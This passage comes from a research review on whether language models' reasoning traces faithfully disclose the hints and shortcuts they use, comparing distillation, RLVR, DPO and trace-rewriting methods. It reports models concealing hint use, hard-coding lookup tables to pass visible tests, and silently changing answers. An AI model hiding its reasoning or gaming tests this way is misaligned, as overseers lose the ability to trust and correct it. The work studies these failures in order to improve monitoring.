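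The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy maths, 0.36 after a mixture and 0.21 after hard problems. This seems to conflict with the idea that selection works best where shortcuts fail. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model found too few right answers on the hard problems to learn much. Its general performance was also much lower after that training. The results are not a direct test of the idea, because it was about reliance and these scores measure disclosure.

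Xiong and colleagues found that monitorability was higher when the answer and the trace attended more to the prompt, and often lower when the answer attended more to the trace. This suggests that monitorability can diverge from the trace's influence on the answer. They warn that a model might mention the hint because it attends strongly to the prompt, while its trace does little to produce the answer. Attention is a crude guide to what influences an output, so they also edited the conclusion of a trace and checked whether the answer changed to match. Qwen3-4B checkpoints with higher monitorability usually did better on this test. For the smaller model, the relationship varied by task.

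In a separate set of experiments, Jia and colleagues found that as ordinary reinforcement learning went on, a model became less likely to acknowledge a hint it had followed. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on competition maths without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The problem was clearer when training included a shortcut. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model learned arithmetic from prompts in which a professor's guess was right 75% of the time. It increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, and its accuracy levelled off near 75%. Changing the guess in the prompt came to affect its answers more than changing the same number in its reasoning trace.

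Differences between the starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Both of Xiong and colleagues' models had already gone through supervised fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, while Jia and colleagues' models had only ordinary instruction training. This would fit the teacher-trace experiment, where a little imitation before RLVR made the student's traces much more useful. But the two studies also differ in their data, hints and ways of judging disclosure, so this explanation is only a hypothesis. Testing it would require running the same reinforcement learning on the same model with and without the earlier fine-tuning.

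### Rewards and updates that favour the trace

If answer-based rewards don't protect reliance, a developer can reward it directly. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the usual reward:

reward = correctness + weight × score

To save computation, the researchers measured causal importance at ten points in each trace instead of at every token. With a weight of 1, rewarding either score generally raised the other too, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR. The method needs no teacher, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks, so it did not reliably help on tasks where the model started with almost no right answers.

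When a score is used as a reward, a model can learn to raise it without reasoning any better. A model could raise sufficiency by copying the question into its trace, so that the reader no longer needs the question. Yu and colleagues checked for this by deleting paraphrases of the question before scoring, and still found an improvement. Causal importance has a different weakness, which they did not test. A model that guesses "17" in its trace and copies the guess into its answer would score high, because its answer depends entirely on the trace. A model could also raise the score by becoming worse at answering early.

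This approach had a far larger effect than selecting traces by score did in 2024. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning scores new samples as the model changes and makes low-scoring ones less probable, while Ley and colleagues fine-tuned on a fixed set of good examples. The tasks and models differ too much between the studies to be sure.

Jia and colleagues kept the samples and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and changed only the way each update affects the weights. In an ordinary update, a right answer strengthens whatever helped to produce it, including any direct link from a hint in the prompt to the answer. They tried four ways to weaken that link:

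- *Update mask*: during the update, the answer tokens cannot attend to the prompt, so they can get information about it only through the trace.
- *Gradient mask*: the answer tokens can still attend to the prompt, but the update doesn't strengthen those connections.
- *Trace-only gradient*: only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the changes in the weights, so the model learns mainly by changing how it processes and writes its reasoning.
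- *Adversarial perturbation*: the researchers disturb the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction chosen to increase the loss, and train the model to cope.

On the arithmetic task, all four methods made the hinted number appear in the trace much more often. This is weak evidence on its own, because the hint was usually right and a model that did the sum correctly would write the same number. Changing the number in the prompt or in the trace gives better evidence. With either mask or the trace-only gradient, the trace influenced the answer at least roughly as much as the prompt did, whereas ordinary training shifted influence towards the prompt. The trace-only gradient also gave much higher accuracy on problems with wrong hints, so it seems to have reduced use of the shortcut as well as exposing it.

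In a second task, Gemma models with 4 and 12 billion parameters had to repair faulty programs and were rewarded based on tests they could see. They learned to cheat by writing a lookup table of the expected outputs. With the 4-billion-parameter model, nearly all programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. After ordinary training, the models almost never disclosed the cheating in their traces and described generic bugs instead. The gradient mask didn't help. With the other changes, the lookup table appeared in the trace much more often, but the models kept cheating. In the published examples, they disclose it largely by writing out the table in the trace before putting it in the program, where a reviewer could have seen it anyway.

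The competition maths experiment is a better test of whether the benefit generalises, because the training contained no hints. The model trained with the trace-only gradient matched the ordinarily trained model on accuracy and followed wrong hints about as often, but around 90% of the relevant traces still disclosed the hints' influence at least implicitly. Jia and colleagues did not run the two masks in this experiment because the computing resources they need grow with the square of the text's length.

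Every run used the same samples and rewards, so selecting by answers cannot by itself explain the loss of disclosure under ordinary training. How the update distributes credit between the trace and the answer also matters. By adjusting that distribution, developers can keep the advantages of on-policy selection without a teacher or a monitor in the training loop. However, the experiments so far involve models of at most 12 billion parameters and shortcuts that are easy to recognise.

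## Comparisons of released models trained by distillation and by reinforcement learning

Developers train released reasoning models for longer and on more varied data than researchers can in most controlled experiments, so comparing released models could show whether the same effects appear in the systems people use. But developers don't assign training methods at random, and two released models almost always differ in more than how they learned to reason.

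Most of these comparisons include the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. DeepSeek made them by supervised fine-tuning alone, without reinforcement learning (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*), so they are fairly pure examples of imitation.

### How often the trace changes the answer

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, compared eight models on multiple-choice questions, including questions on everyday knowledge and science and questions from law-school admission tests. Three models were distilled from R1, and three were instruction-tuned assistants with no special training in reasoning. The researchers classed the other two, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, as trained by reinforcement learning. They asked each model for an answer before its reasoning trace began and again after every step.

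The distilled models' final answer differed from their first one in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for the instruction-tuned models and 24% for the RL-trained ones. At face value, imitation produced far more reliance on the trace than selection did. The accuracy figures for the three largest comparable models make this less convincing:

| Accuracy without a trace → with one | CommonsenseQA | LSAT reading | LSAT analytical reasoning |
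|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 87 → 86 | 87 → 82 | 34 → 36 |
| QwQ-32B (RL-trained) | 84 → 87 | 85 → 90 | 40 → 93 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (distilled) | 19 → 86 | 86 → 86 | 37 → 80 |

CommonsenseQA has five options, so the distilled model's first answers were no better than guesses. But the same model scored 86% on the reading questions without a trace, and the instruction-tuned model, built from the same pretrained model, scored 87% on CommonsenseQA. The distilled model probably contains the everyday facts but performs badly when made to answer without its usual trace. A random first guess among five options differs from the final answer 80% of the time, so guessing could account for much of the 65%. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' measure of initial uncertainty, which runs from 0 to 1, averaged 0.59 for the distilled models on CommonsenseQA and less than 0.15 for the other two groups.

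The analytical reasoning questions give a fairer comparison, because all three models have similar accuracy on them without a trace. The trace raised accuracy by 53 points for the RL-trained model, 43 for the distilled one and 2 for the instruction-tuned one. So on questions it couldn't answer directly, the RL-trained model benefited from its trace at least as much as the distilled model did. This fits the theory that selection leaves the trace unused mainly on questions the model can answer without it.

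Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tracked the probability of the final answer through the trace. In the distilled models, this probability often jumped at the last step, which they interpret as a sign that the model needed the whole trace. But the trace often states the answer in its last step, so the jump may only mean that the model reads the answer there, as the smaller models did in Garcia's tests with corrupted answer lines.

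### Reliance without disclosure, and the reverse

The same study tested disclosure with two cues: the line about a Stanford professor that Zaman and Srivastava describe, and a block of metadata with a randomly chosen option in an answer field. Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked at answers that switched to the cued option and counted a trace as disclosing only if it contained an acknowledgment that the cue was used. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

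| Model | Professor, CommonsenseQA | Professor, GPQA | Metadata, CommonsenseQA | Metadata, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three instruction-tuned models | 0.01–0.04 | 0.01–0.11 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |
| Qwen3-32B (RL-trained) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| QwQ-32B (RL-trained) | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
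| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

Both kinds of reasoning model disclosed the cues much more often than the instruction-tuned models did, which agrees with an early research note, *Inference time compute more faithful*. Distilled and RL-trained models did not clearly differ on the professor cue, but the RL-trained models disclosed the metadata cue more often. Size explains part of that gap, since the 32-billion-parameter distilled model disclosed the cue much more often than the two small ones, but some of the gap remains between models of equal size.

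The small students almost never disclosed the metadata cue, yet their traces seemed to influence their answers. When R1-Distill-Qwen-7B switched to the cued option without acknowledging the cue, its confidence in that option was typically low at first and rose as the trace went on. By contrast, when QwQ-32B's trace acknowledged the cue on GPQA, the model's confidence in the cued option was high before the trace began and hardly changed, so there was little sign that it relied on the trace.

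*Thought Branches* suggests that a hint acts as a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. If so, a trace can steer the model towards the hinted answer, and pass a test of reliance, without mentioning the hint. The Alignment Forum post *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that such traces are often more than after-the-fact rationalisations. It also suggests that they omit the hint because mentioning it may not help the model reach the answer, as sentences in a trace usually do.

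The evidence for this route in the distilled models is suggestive at best, because their confidence also rose when they acknowledged the cue, and they start near chance on many questions with or without a cue. A better test would be to remove the cue from the prompt once the trace is complete. If the model still chose the cued option, the cue must have influenced the answer through the trace.

### Inserting a flawed argument

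Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, tested twelve released reasoning models by extending Lanham and colleagues' test, which planted mistakes in a model's reasoning. They inserted a whole argument for a wrong answer instead of one mistaken sentence.

1. The model solves a problem normally. A judge model, OpenAI's o3, reads the trace, any closing explanation and the final answer, and records which answer each part supports. They call this the part's *stance*.
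2. The model gets the same problem again, but its trace now begins with a flawed argument that o3 wrote. The argument contains a subtle slip and leads to one particular wrong answer.
3. The model continues from there, and the judge records the stances again.
4. The researchers drop any problem on which the model had already reached that wrong answer in step 1. The share of problems left is the *coverage*.

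A case counts as faithful if it meets three conditions:

- In the normal run, each part has the same stance as the text before it, or explicitly identifies what was wrong with that text.
- The same holds in the run with the flawed argument.
- The flawed argument changed the stance of the reasoning or of the answer.

The benchmark has 7,186 problems. About half of the cases were faithful. Scores were lowest on code (24%) and maths (28%) and highest on legal questions (70%). In most failures, the model changed its stance after the flawed argument without explaining why, so the benchmark mainly tests consistency. Fewer failures came from not meeting the third condition, *reliance* on the inserted text. Accuracy predicted the score poorly once Han and colleagues adjusted for model and task.

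The models' scores did not divide neatly by training method. The four models distilled from R1 scored between 56 and 64. Qwen3-32B scored highest, at 73, while OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which also went through reinforcement learning, scored 32 and 28.

The gpt-oss models often changed stance where their own reasoning took over from the inserted argument. The Qwen and R1 families more often changed stance later, between their own reasoning and the closing explanation or answer. The later change is worse for a reader, because the model's own reasoning then supports a different answer from the one it gives. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), which altered the concluding logic of traces from six released models, also reports that final answers often did not match the trace's conclusion.

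### Adding reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned model

Comparing versions of one model removes many of the differences between families. Han and colleagues did this with Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and with Olmo-3-7B, using checkpoints that the developers had published:

| Training after pretraining | MiMo-7B score | MiMo-7B coverage | Olmo-3-7B score | Olmo-3-7B coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 69% | 65.9 | 42% |
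| SFT | 60.1 | 74% | 61.4 | 70% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 58.7 | 54% | – | – |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 72% | 50.9 | 73% |

MiMo scored 13.7 points lower, and Olmo 10.5 points lower, with reinforcement learning after SFT than with SFT alone. Han and colleagues attribute the drops to the reward, which checks the format and the final answer but not whether the reasoning leads to that answer. However, the version of MiMo trained by reinforcement learning alone had the same kind of reward and scored only 0.6 points below the base model, which counts against this explanation.

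Some rows are hard to compare because their coverage differs. A weaker model reaches the flawed argument's answer on its own more often, so more of its problems drop out, and those that remain may be easier or harder than average. Olmo's fall from 65.9 to 61.4 after SFT is hard to interpret because coverage rose from 42% to 70%. The comparison between SFT and SFT followed by reinforcement learning is fairer because coverage hardly changed in either family.

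On maths, the MiMo model with both stages scored 7.1, compared with 33.5 for the version trained by reinforcement learning alone. It also scored much lower on questions about medical abstracts, but higher on law (85.8 against 77.9) and slightly higher on tables and code. A capable model should find it easiest to see that the inserted argument is wrong when the subject is maths, so the low maths score may partly reflect successful correction.

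Han and colleagues also applied a publicly available reward for reasoning steps to the R1 students' outputs. Inconsistent outputs scored slightly higher on average than consistent ones (0.67 against 0.63). This pattern held for just two of the four students, so it suggests only that such a reward fails to penalise inconsistency.

These results don't necessarily conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that training on a few teacher traces before RLVR raised a model's reliance on its trace, because the two studies measure different things. A model could rely heavily on its own trace in normal use and still change its stance without explanation when someone else's argument appears in that trace.

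*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) states that RLVR reduces faithfulness by 10 to 14 points. It cites RFEval for this, and the range matches the drops of 10.5 and 13.7 points that RFEval reports, so the claim is not independent evidence.

### The stage between SFT and RLVR

In a LessWrong post, Arav Dhoot tracked disclosure across four public checkpoints of Olmo-3: the pretrained model and the versions after SFT, direct preference optimisation (DPO) and RLVR. DPO trains a model on pairs of replies, making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Dhoot took 100 questions that the pretrained model could often answer, placed metadata containing a wrong answer above each one, and sampled 20 responses per question from each checkpoint.

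The pretrained model followed the hint in about one response in ten. It had the highest rate of concealment (following the hint without disclosing it), but mostly because it rambled or repeated the question. After SFT, the model followed the hint nearly twice as often, but concealment fell to 43%, the lowest of any stage. In about half of the responses Dhoot examined, the model worked out the right answer, noted that the metadata indicated a different one, and chose that one anyway.

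Concealment rose above 50% after DPO. The model now often changed a constant or dropped a minus sign partway through the calculation, so that the hinted answer seemed to follow from it. RLVR reduced hint-following to its lowest level but made little difference to concealment. A smaller test on GPQA showed a similar pattern.

In this model, imitation increased disclosure, and the later loss came mainly from DPO. RFEval compares Olmo's SFT version with one that adds reinforcement learning, but the public release also has a DPO stage between the two. At least some of Olmo's 10.5-point drop may therefore come from DPO. MiMo is the better evidence that RLVR causes such a drop, but it is a single model family.

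Dhoot's concealment rates cover only the responses that followed the hint, and that group differs between checkpoints. Comparing the checkpoints question by question reduces this problem but does not remove it. The descriptions of typical behaviour also depend on another model's reading of the transcripts, which Dhoot checked by hand.

### A causal study that favours RLVR

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, concluded that RLVR improves the causal structure of reasoning and that distillation doesn't. They tested two influences on the answer separately. First they replaced the model's written reasoning with random reasoning. Then they kept the original reasoning and added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. They measured each influence by the relative loss of accuracy:

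effect = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

DeepSeek-R1 got 99.0% of three-digit multiplications right. Randomising its written steps lowered this to 65.2%, while a wrong suggestion lowered it only to 98.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Fu and colleagues call this structure ideal because the answer depends on the reasoning and not on the suggestion.

QwQ-32B and R1 each had the ideal structure on five of six maths and logic tasks. Three R1 students and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each had it on three. Where the students lacked it, they had mostly failed the condition about suggestions. Randomising the reasoning significantly affected the students' answers in 17 of 18 combinations of student and task, and QwQ-32B's answers on five of six tasks. This study therefore gives no reason to think that distilled models ignore their reasoning, which agrees with Lewis-Lim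 and colleagues.

Counting ideal structures also exaggerates small differences. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a wrong suggestion had a significant effect of 2.3% on multiplication, which ruled out an ideal result, while its 2.2% effect on addition was not significant and did not count against the model. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct have the same number of ideal results, although the average effect across the six tasks was 2.5% for the first and 5.3% for the second.

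The test also provides little evidence about the long reasoning that these models write first. R1 writes a long exploratory trace followed by a short explanation. Randomising only the trace changed its accuracy by less than 2% on every task, and never significantly. The model could still read the answer from the intact explanation. A model could therefore get an ideal result on this test while using only the last few lines of its reasoning.

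Fu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with RLVR, which raised its number of ideal results from one to four. The average effect of the reasoning on the answer fell from 61.2% to 58.7%. The improvement came from a drop in the average effect of suggestions, from 7.5% to 5.5%, although their effect on addition rose from 7.2% to 20.4%.

Another experiment compared versions of the 3-billion-parameter base model trained on the same maths dataset by distillation and by RLVR. The distilled version did better on ordinary MATH-500 problems, but the RLVR version did better when the problems contained irrelevant statements such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5".

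Dhoot also found that models followed hints least after RLVR, so reinforcement learning may well make models harder to distract. This helps users who want right answers, but it doesn't show that the models are more open about the hints they use. A model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose, and when it does follow one, it may be no more likely to say so than before, or even less likely.

### Misleading labels and imperfect matches

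Released models are hard to sort into "distilled" and "RL-trained", and some studies don't try. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) defines reasoning models to include both kinds, so an average over them can't separate the effects of distillation from those of reinforcement learning.

The largest Qwen3 model was trained with reinforcement learning, but Qwen3-8B was not. Yamaguchi and colleagues explain that Qwen3-8B learned to reason by off-policy and on-policy distillation from that largest model. Han and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B scored 42 on RFEval and Qwen3-32B scored 73, and they discuss the difference as an effect of size. If Qwen3-32B was trained with reinforcement learning, as Lewis-Lim and colleagues classify it, the two models differ in training method as well as size. Qwen3-8B's score also includes a paper-review task on which it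 scored 3 and often wrote no reasoning trace.

Much of the case for reinforcement learning rests on results from QwQ-32B, whose developers have not published its full training recipe. Lewis-Lim and colleagues assume that the recipe resembles R1's, which included fine-tuning on collected traces. Fu and colleagues describe the model as almost entirely a product of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If Fu and colleagues are wrong, they are comparing imitation with a mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning.

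Basu and Chakraborty mislabel two distilled models, which reverses the meaning of one of their main results. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning traces of 16 models and counted how often the answer changed. On grade-school maths, it changed 91% of the time for the model they call DeepSeek-R1-32B and 93% for DeepSeek-R1-70B, but less than 10% for several general-purpose models. They conclude that reinforcement learning makes reasoning genuine. However, their methods section lists the two models as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which learned by imitation. With the correct labels, the result suggests that distilled models rely heavily on their traces.

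I would not put much weight on it even then.

Very few sentences in a trace should matter so much that removing any one of them changes the answer nine times out of ten. A model would get the same high score if it answered the follow-up prompt erratically, or in a form that the scoring program misread. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected one such fault in their program for extracting answers on a news-classification task, Claude Opus's score fell from 73% to 3.5%.

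Even careful matching leaves some differences between models uncontrolled. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired models distilled from R1 with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models at three sizes. At each step of a trace, they read the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal activations. They defined *alignment* as the share of steps at which either this probability was above 0.3 and the trace had already stated the correct answer, or neither was true.

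| Size | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.724 | 0.719 | −0.005 |
| 14 billion | 0.501 | 0.557 | +0.056 |
| 32 billion | 0.663 | 0.557 | −0.106 |

The drop at the largest size comes almost entirely from one benchmark, and shrinks to 0.012 without it. So distillation did not consistently change how well the text tracked the timing of the internal answer. At 32 billion parameters, though, steps written after the internal answer had stopped changing fell from 57.6% of mismatches to 37.4%, while confident disagreements between the internal signal and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A monitor designed to detect steps written after the answer has settled might miss these disagreements.

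The models in the smallest pair have different starting points, because DeepSeek built its 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on a version of Qwen2.5 specialised for maths. The controls also had their own instruction training, so each pair compares two kinds of post-training. None of the distilled models has a counterpart that differs only in lacking distillation. Outsiders also cannot check whether test questions, or traces that discuss hints, appeared in the training data of only one model in a pair.

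### Ignoring an error and correcting it

In 2026, Ayush Anand reported evidence that distilled models reason less faithfully. Anand injected arithmetic errors into reasoning traces on GSM8K problems. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini caught the errors and recovered up to 90.2% of the time, while distilled students often reached the right answer without correcting the faulty step. The students' measured rate of unfaithful reasoning rose with model size, reaching 47.8% in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and 44.8% in a 70-billion-parameter Llama student.

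DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the models in this comparison differ in size as well as training. The o3-mini result may have another problem, because when Han and colleagues tried to insert arguments into closed models' reasoning, the models often treated the text as the user's. A model may be more willing to challenge a user's arithmetic than its own.

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) found that, among 15 open models, those with higher benchmark scores were often more easily misled by distracting reasoning. Distilled models also inherited their teacher's poor recovery from such distractions, even when every trace they had trained on was correct. These results complicate the idea that reinforcement learning teaches recovery and imitation loses it, since some of a distilled model's weakness may come from its particular teacher.

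There is also a question about what a model ought to do with an error that someone else has put in its trace. Suppose the answer to a problem is 8 × 9, and the inserted text says that this is 64. The model could respond in several ways:

| What the model does next | Verdict under RFEval's criterion | Does the model's own text account for its answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on 64 and answers 64 | Faithful | Yes |
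| Writes that 8 × 9 is 72, not 64, and answers 72 | Unfaithful, because neither its reasoning nor its answer changed | Yes |
| Starts again without comment, works out 72 and answers 72 | Unfaithful | Yes, apart from the unexplained restart |
| Builds on 64, then answers 72 | Unfaithful | No |

Only the last response is clear evidence of decoupling. The second is what most people would want, but it fails RFEval's third condition whenever the correction brings the model back to its original answer. Training that makes a model better at noticing errors can therefore lower its score. Most of the failures across the twelve models were unexplained changes of stance, so open correction can't account for them. But that category combines the third and fourth responses, which are very different for someone reading the trace.

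Where the models failed helps to separate the two. The gpt-oss models often changed stance as soon as their own reasoning began, which looks like the silent restart. The R1 students changed later, which is closer to the fourth response. So the gpt-oss models may have failed more often but less seriously. Anand's results are consistent with this, since the students reportedly go past the error while the teachers correct it openly.

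Even the fourth response may not predict how a model handles its own mistakes. Wu and colleagues' small models recognised planted errors far more often than errors of the kind they made themselves. A model that overrides a planted 64 because it computes the right product may still rely on a wrong product of its own.

Anand interprets the students' behaviour as a sign that the trace is a dummy scratchpad, which gives the model more computation without guiding it. Before the larger students began reasoning, the right answer was among their ten most probable internal predictions 94.1% of the time. This is a lenient test, and the students evidently couldn't always use that information to answer, because their accuracy fell to 33.9% when Anand removed the trace. If these figures hold up, the students need a trace to answer well but can tolerate a wrong step in it, so cutting the trace and corrupting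 it would give conflicting results, as they might for the maze models trained on swapped traces.

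## Experiments that rewrite reasoning to make it more faithful

In the experiments so far, the people and models who wrote the training traces were trying to solve a problem, or occasionally to get it wrong, rather than to describe how the student model reached its answer. An editor who tried to describe that process might bring the trace closer to the student's computation. This would be the best counterexample to the view that rewriting makes stated reasoning less faithful.

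Several groups have tried this since 2025, mostly with planted hints, because an editor can check whether a hint changed the answer.

### Adding the missing admission

Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call their method *verbalisation fine-tuning*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct questions from MMLU with seven kinds of cue, such as a professor's opinion or metadata containing an answer. Every cue pointed to a wrong option. They built training examples from two of the seven kinds:

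1. The model answers each question with and without the cue.
2. If the cue changes the answer and the trace doesn't admit it, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, edits a trace. It starts from the trace the model wrote without the cue, adds an acknowledgement of the cue, and changes the conclusion to the cued option.
3. If the cue makes no difference, the example pairs the cued question with the trace written without the cue.
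4. The researchers fine-tune the model on these examples and some ordinary questions.

The editor has access to the answer while editing. This did serious harm in Lee and colleagues' maths experiments, but in this experiment accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 73% to 70%.

Fine-tuning on the edited traces moderately increased disclosure. For the five kinds of cue missing from those traces, the share of answer-changing cues that the model disclosed rose from 8% to 43%. When a cue had not affected the answer, only 3% of traces claimed that it had.

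Turpin and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning that rewarded the cued wrong answer, to imitate a faulty reward that a model learns to exploit. This stage used all seven kinds of cue. For comparison, they put two other versions of the model through the same stage, one with no preparation and one first trained to ignore cues.

| Preparation | Disclosure before RL | Disclosure after RL | Undisclosed cue-following after RL |
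|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% of responses |
| Edited traces | 43% | 94% | 6% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |

All three versions ended up following the cues almost every time, but they differed in how often they admitted it. The reward did not depend on whether the model admitted using the cue. The admission rate probably rose from 43% to 94% because a trace that names the cue as its reason usually ends in the cued answer, so rewarding that answer also reinforces the admission. The few o3-mini traces that Yu and colleagues used before RLVR seem to have worked similarly, by giving RLVR something useful to reinforce.

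The admissions became less informative during this stage. Beforehand, most named both the cued option and the one the evidence favoured. Afterwards, most were closer to "I notice I have a hint that the correct answer is C." By the end, the model was influenced almost every time and claimed to be almost every time, so the 94% can't show whether it could tell influenced answers from uninfluenced ones. Earlier in the stage, when both kinds still occurred, its average accuracy across the two kinds peaked at 77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

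### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a stricter criterion. They count a trace as faithful if another model, the *simulator*, can use it to predict how the student would answer an altered question. The trace therefore has to mention a cue's influence when, and only when, the cue influenced the answer.

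1. The researchers take a two-option question and insert a cue. The altered question is the same one without the cue.
2. The student answers both versions.
3. The simulator reads the cued question with the student's trace and answer, and predicts the student's answer to the version without the cue. It also makes a prediction without seeing the trace, to show how much the trace helped.
4. If the prediction made with the trace is wrong, an untrained copy of the student rewrites the trace to say that the cue influenced it. The copy gets up to ten attempts to write one from which the simulator predicts correctly.
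5. The student trains on the faithful traces, and also trains to make the unfaithful ones less probable. The cycle then repeats, for up to six rounds.

The loss for a question with one trace of each kind is

loss = −R × log p(faithful trace) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(unfaithful trace))

where each p also covers the answer that follows the trace. The weight R is 5 when the trace changed whether the simulator was right. This choice has a side effect. A trace usually helps the simulator only when the cue swayed the answer, so a large R also rewards being swayed. Hase and Potts settled on 5 because it kept the student's susceptibility to cues roughly constant.

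They report monitor accuracy as the square root of the product of the detection rate and the clearance rate, so a monitor that never raises an alarm scores zero. On MMLU questions with cues, training raised this score by 35 points for gpt-oss-120b. On SNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the detection rate rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. A smaller model trained on MMLU also gained 28 to 47 points on three datasets on other subjects that it had not trained on.

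Hase and Potts also compared rewriting with reinforcement learning on the same reward, using eight of the student's own samples per question and no rewritten traces:

| | With rewriting | RL alone |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a score of 78 | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| Score on kinds of cue not used in training | 81 | About 67 |
| Average trace length (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

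This is the clearest result in favour of rewriting. Rewriting and reinforcement learning were used for the same goal, and rewriting was about five times as efficient and generalised better. Reinforcement learning can only reward admissions that the student already makes, and this student seldom made them.

The gains were much smaller when a model wrote the altered questions freely, for example by swapping "most" for "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral one. The simulator's accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, it rose just as much without the trace, so the student's answers had become more predictable but its traces had not become more informative. There was no gain on MMLU. Rewriting was also harder with these questions. All ten attempts failed for 20% to 30% of the unfaithful traces, so the researchers added more of the student's own samples.

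Training also did little for cues that argue against an option, such as a code comment marking it as incorrect. For a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, the score rose from 34 to 72 on cues that favour an option, but only from 53 to 57 on cues that argue against one. The student had trained on the same four discouraging cues and fitted the training examples perfectly, so the problem was applying what it had learned to new questions, not transferring it from one kind of cue to the other. Hase and Potts suggest that the cause may be language models' general difficulty with negation.

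### Edited traces compared with the model's own

Two papers from October 2026 train for monitorability by other routes. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained three versions of each model on prompts that contained extra evidence, answer cues, pressure to underperform or an incentive to deceive. Only one of the three used edited traces:

- *Supervised fine-tuning*: a frozen copy of the student writes the traces with private guidance to explain how it used or rejected the added material. Another model screens them and lightly revises some. The copy never sees the reference answer.
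- *Reinforcement learning*: the student writes its own traces. The reward is +4 if the answer shows the targeted behaviour and the trace attributes it to the added material, −2 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is.
- *On-policy self-distillation*: the student writes its own traces, and a frozen copy that has the private guidance scores them token by token.

These are the gains in monitorability on a 100-point scale, averaged over three monitor models:

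| Student | SFT on guided, partly edited traces | Reinforcement learning | On-policy self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +7.4 | +5.2 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +2.8 | +2.7 | +2.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) | +13.6 | +20.0 | +7.3 |

No method is consistently best, and the comparison isn't fair because the fine-tuned versions got more passes through the data and more tuning. Still, the partly edited traces did no visible damage compared with the model's own traces. The reinforcement learning reward is worrying because it gives the highest reward to a model that openly deceives and none to a model that doesn't deceive at all.

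Fu and colleagues also identify a problem with scores like these. Some answers that match a hint would have occurred without it, so flagging them doesn't detect the hint's influence. Suppose the answer the hint points to appears 80% of the time with the hint and 20% without it, and the monitor flags 60% of those that appear with the hint. The hint caused at least three quarters of those answers, and the monitor could have caught between 47% and 80% of the ones it caused, depending on which answers were flagged. The usual correction, also used for the gains above, takes the upper figure. Scores rose in all 27 combinations of student, method and monitor with the upper figure, and in 26 with the lower one. Fu and colleagues say that this does not establish that the traces are more faithful.

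Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use no edited traces and no monitor during training. The student samples several traces for a prompt, and the reward measures how much better its own trace predicts an output than the others do:

reward = [log p(output given its own trace) − log(average p(output) over all the sampled traces)] ÷ output length

If a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.3 on average, the reward is log 3, or 1.10. If it has a probability of 0.9 after every trace, the reward is zero, because the answer doesn't depend on which trace the model writes. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, since it could otherwise turn its traces into a private code.

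Anwar and colleagues tested this kind of rewriting on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and hide it. After training, a monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating, up from 1.4%. Cheating also fell, from 86% of solutions to 27%. Much of the improvement was therefore what they call *replacement*, in which the model does something else, rather than *revelation*, in which the stated reasoning exposes what the model was already doing.

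They also measured reliance directly, by counting traces with at least one passage that shifted the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In gpt-oss-120b, the share of such traces on GPQA-Diamond rose from 42% to at most 46%. The margins of error overlap and the traces got longer, so this is only weak evidence that the answers depend more on the reasoning.

### Rewriting for brevity

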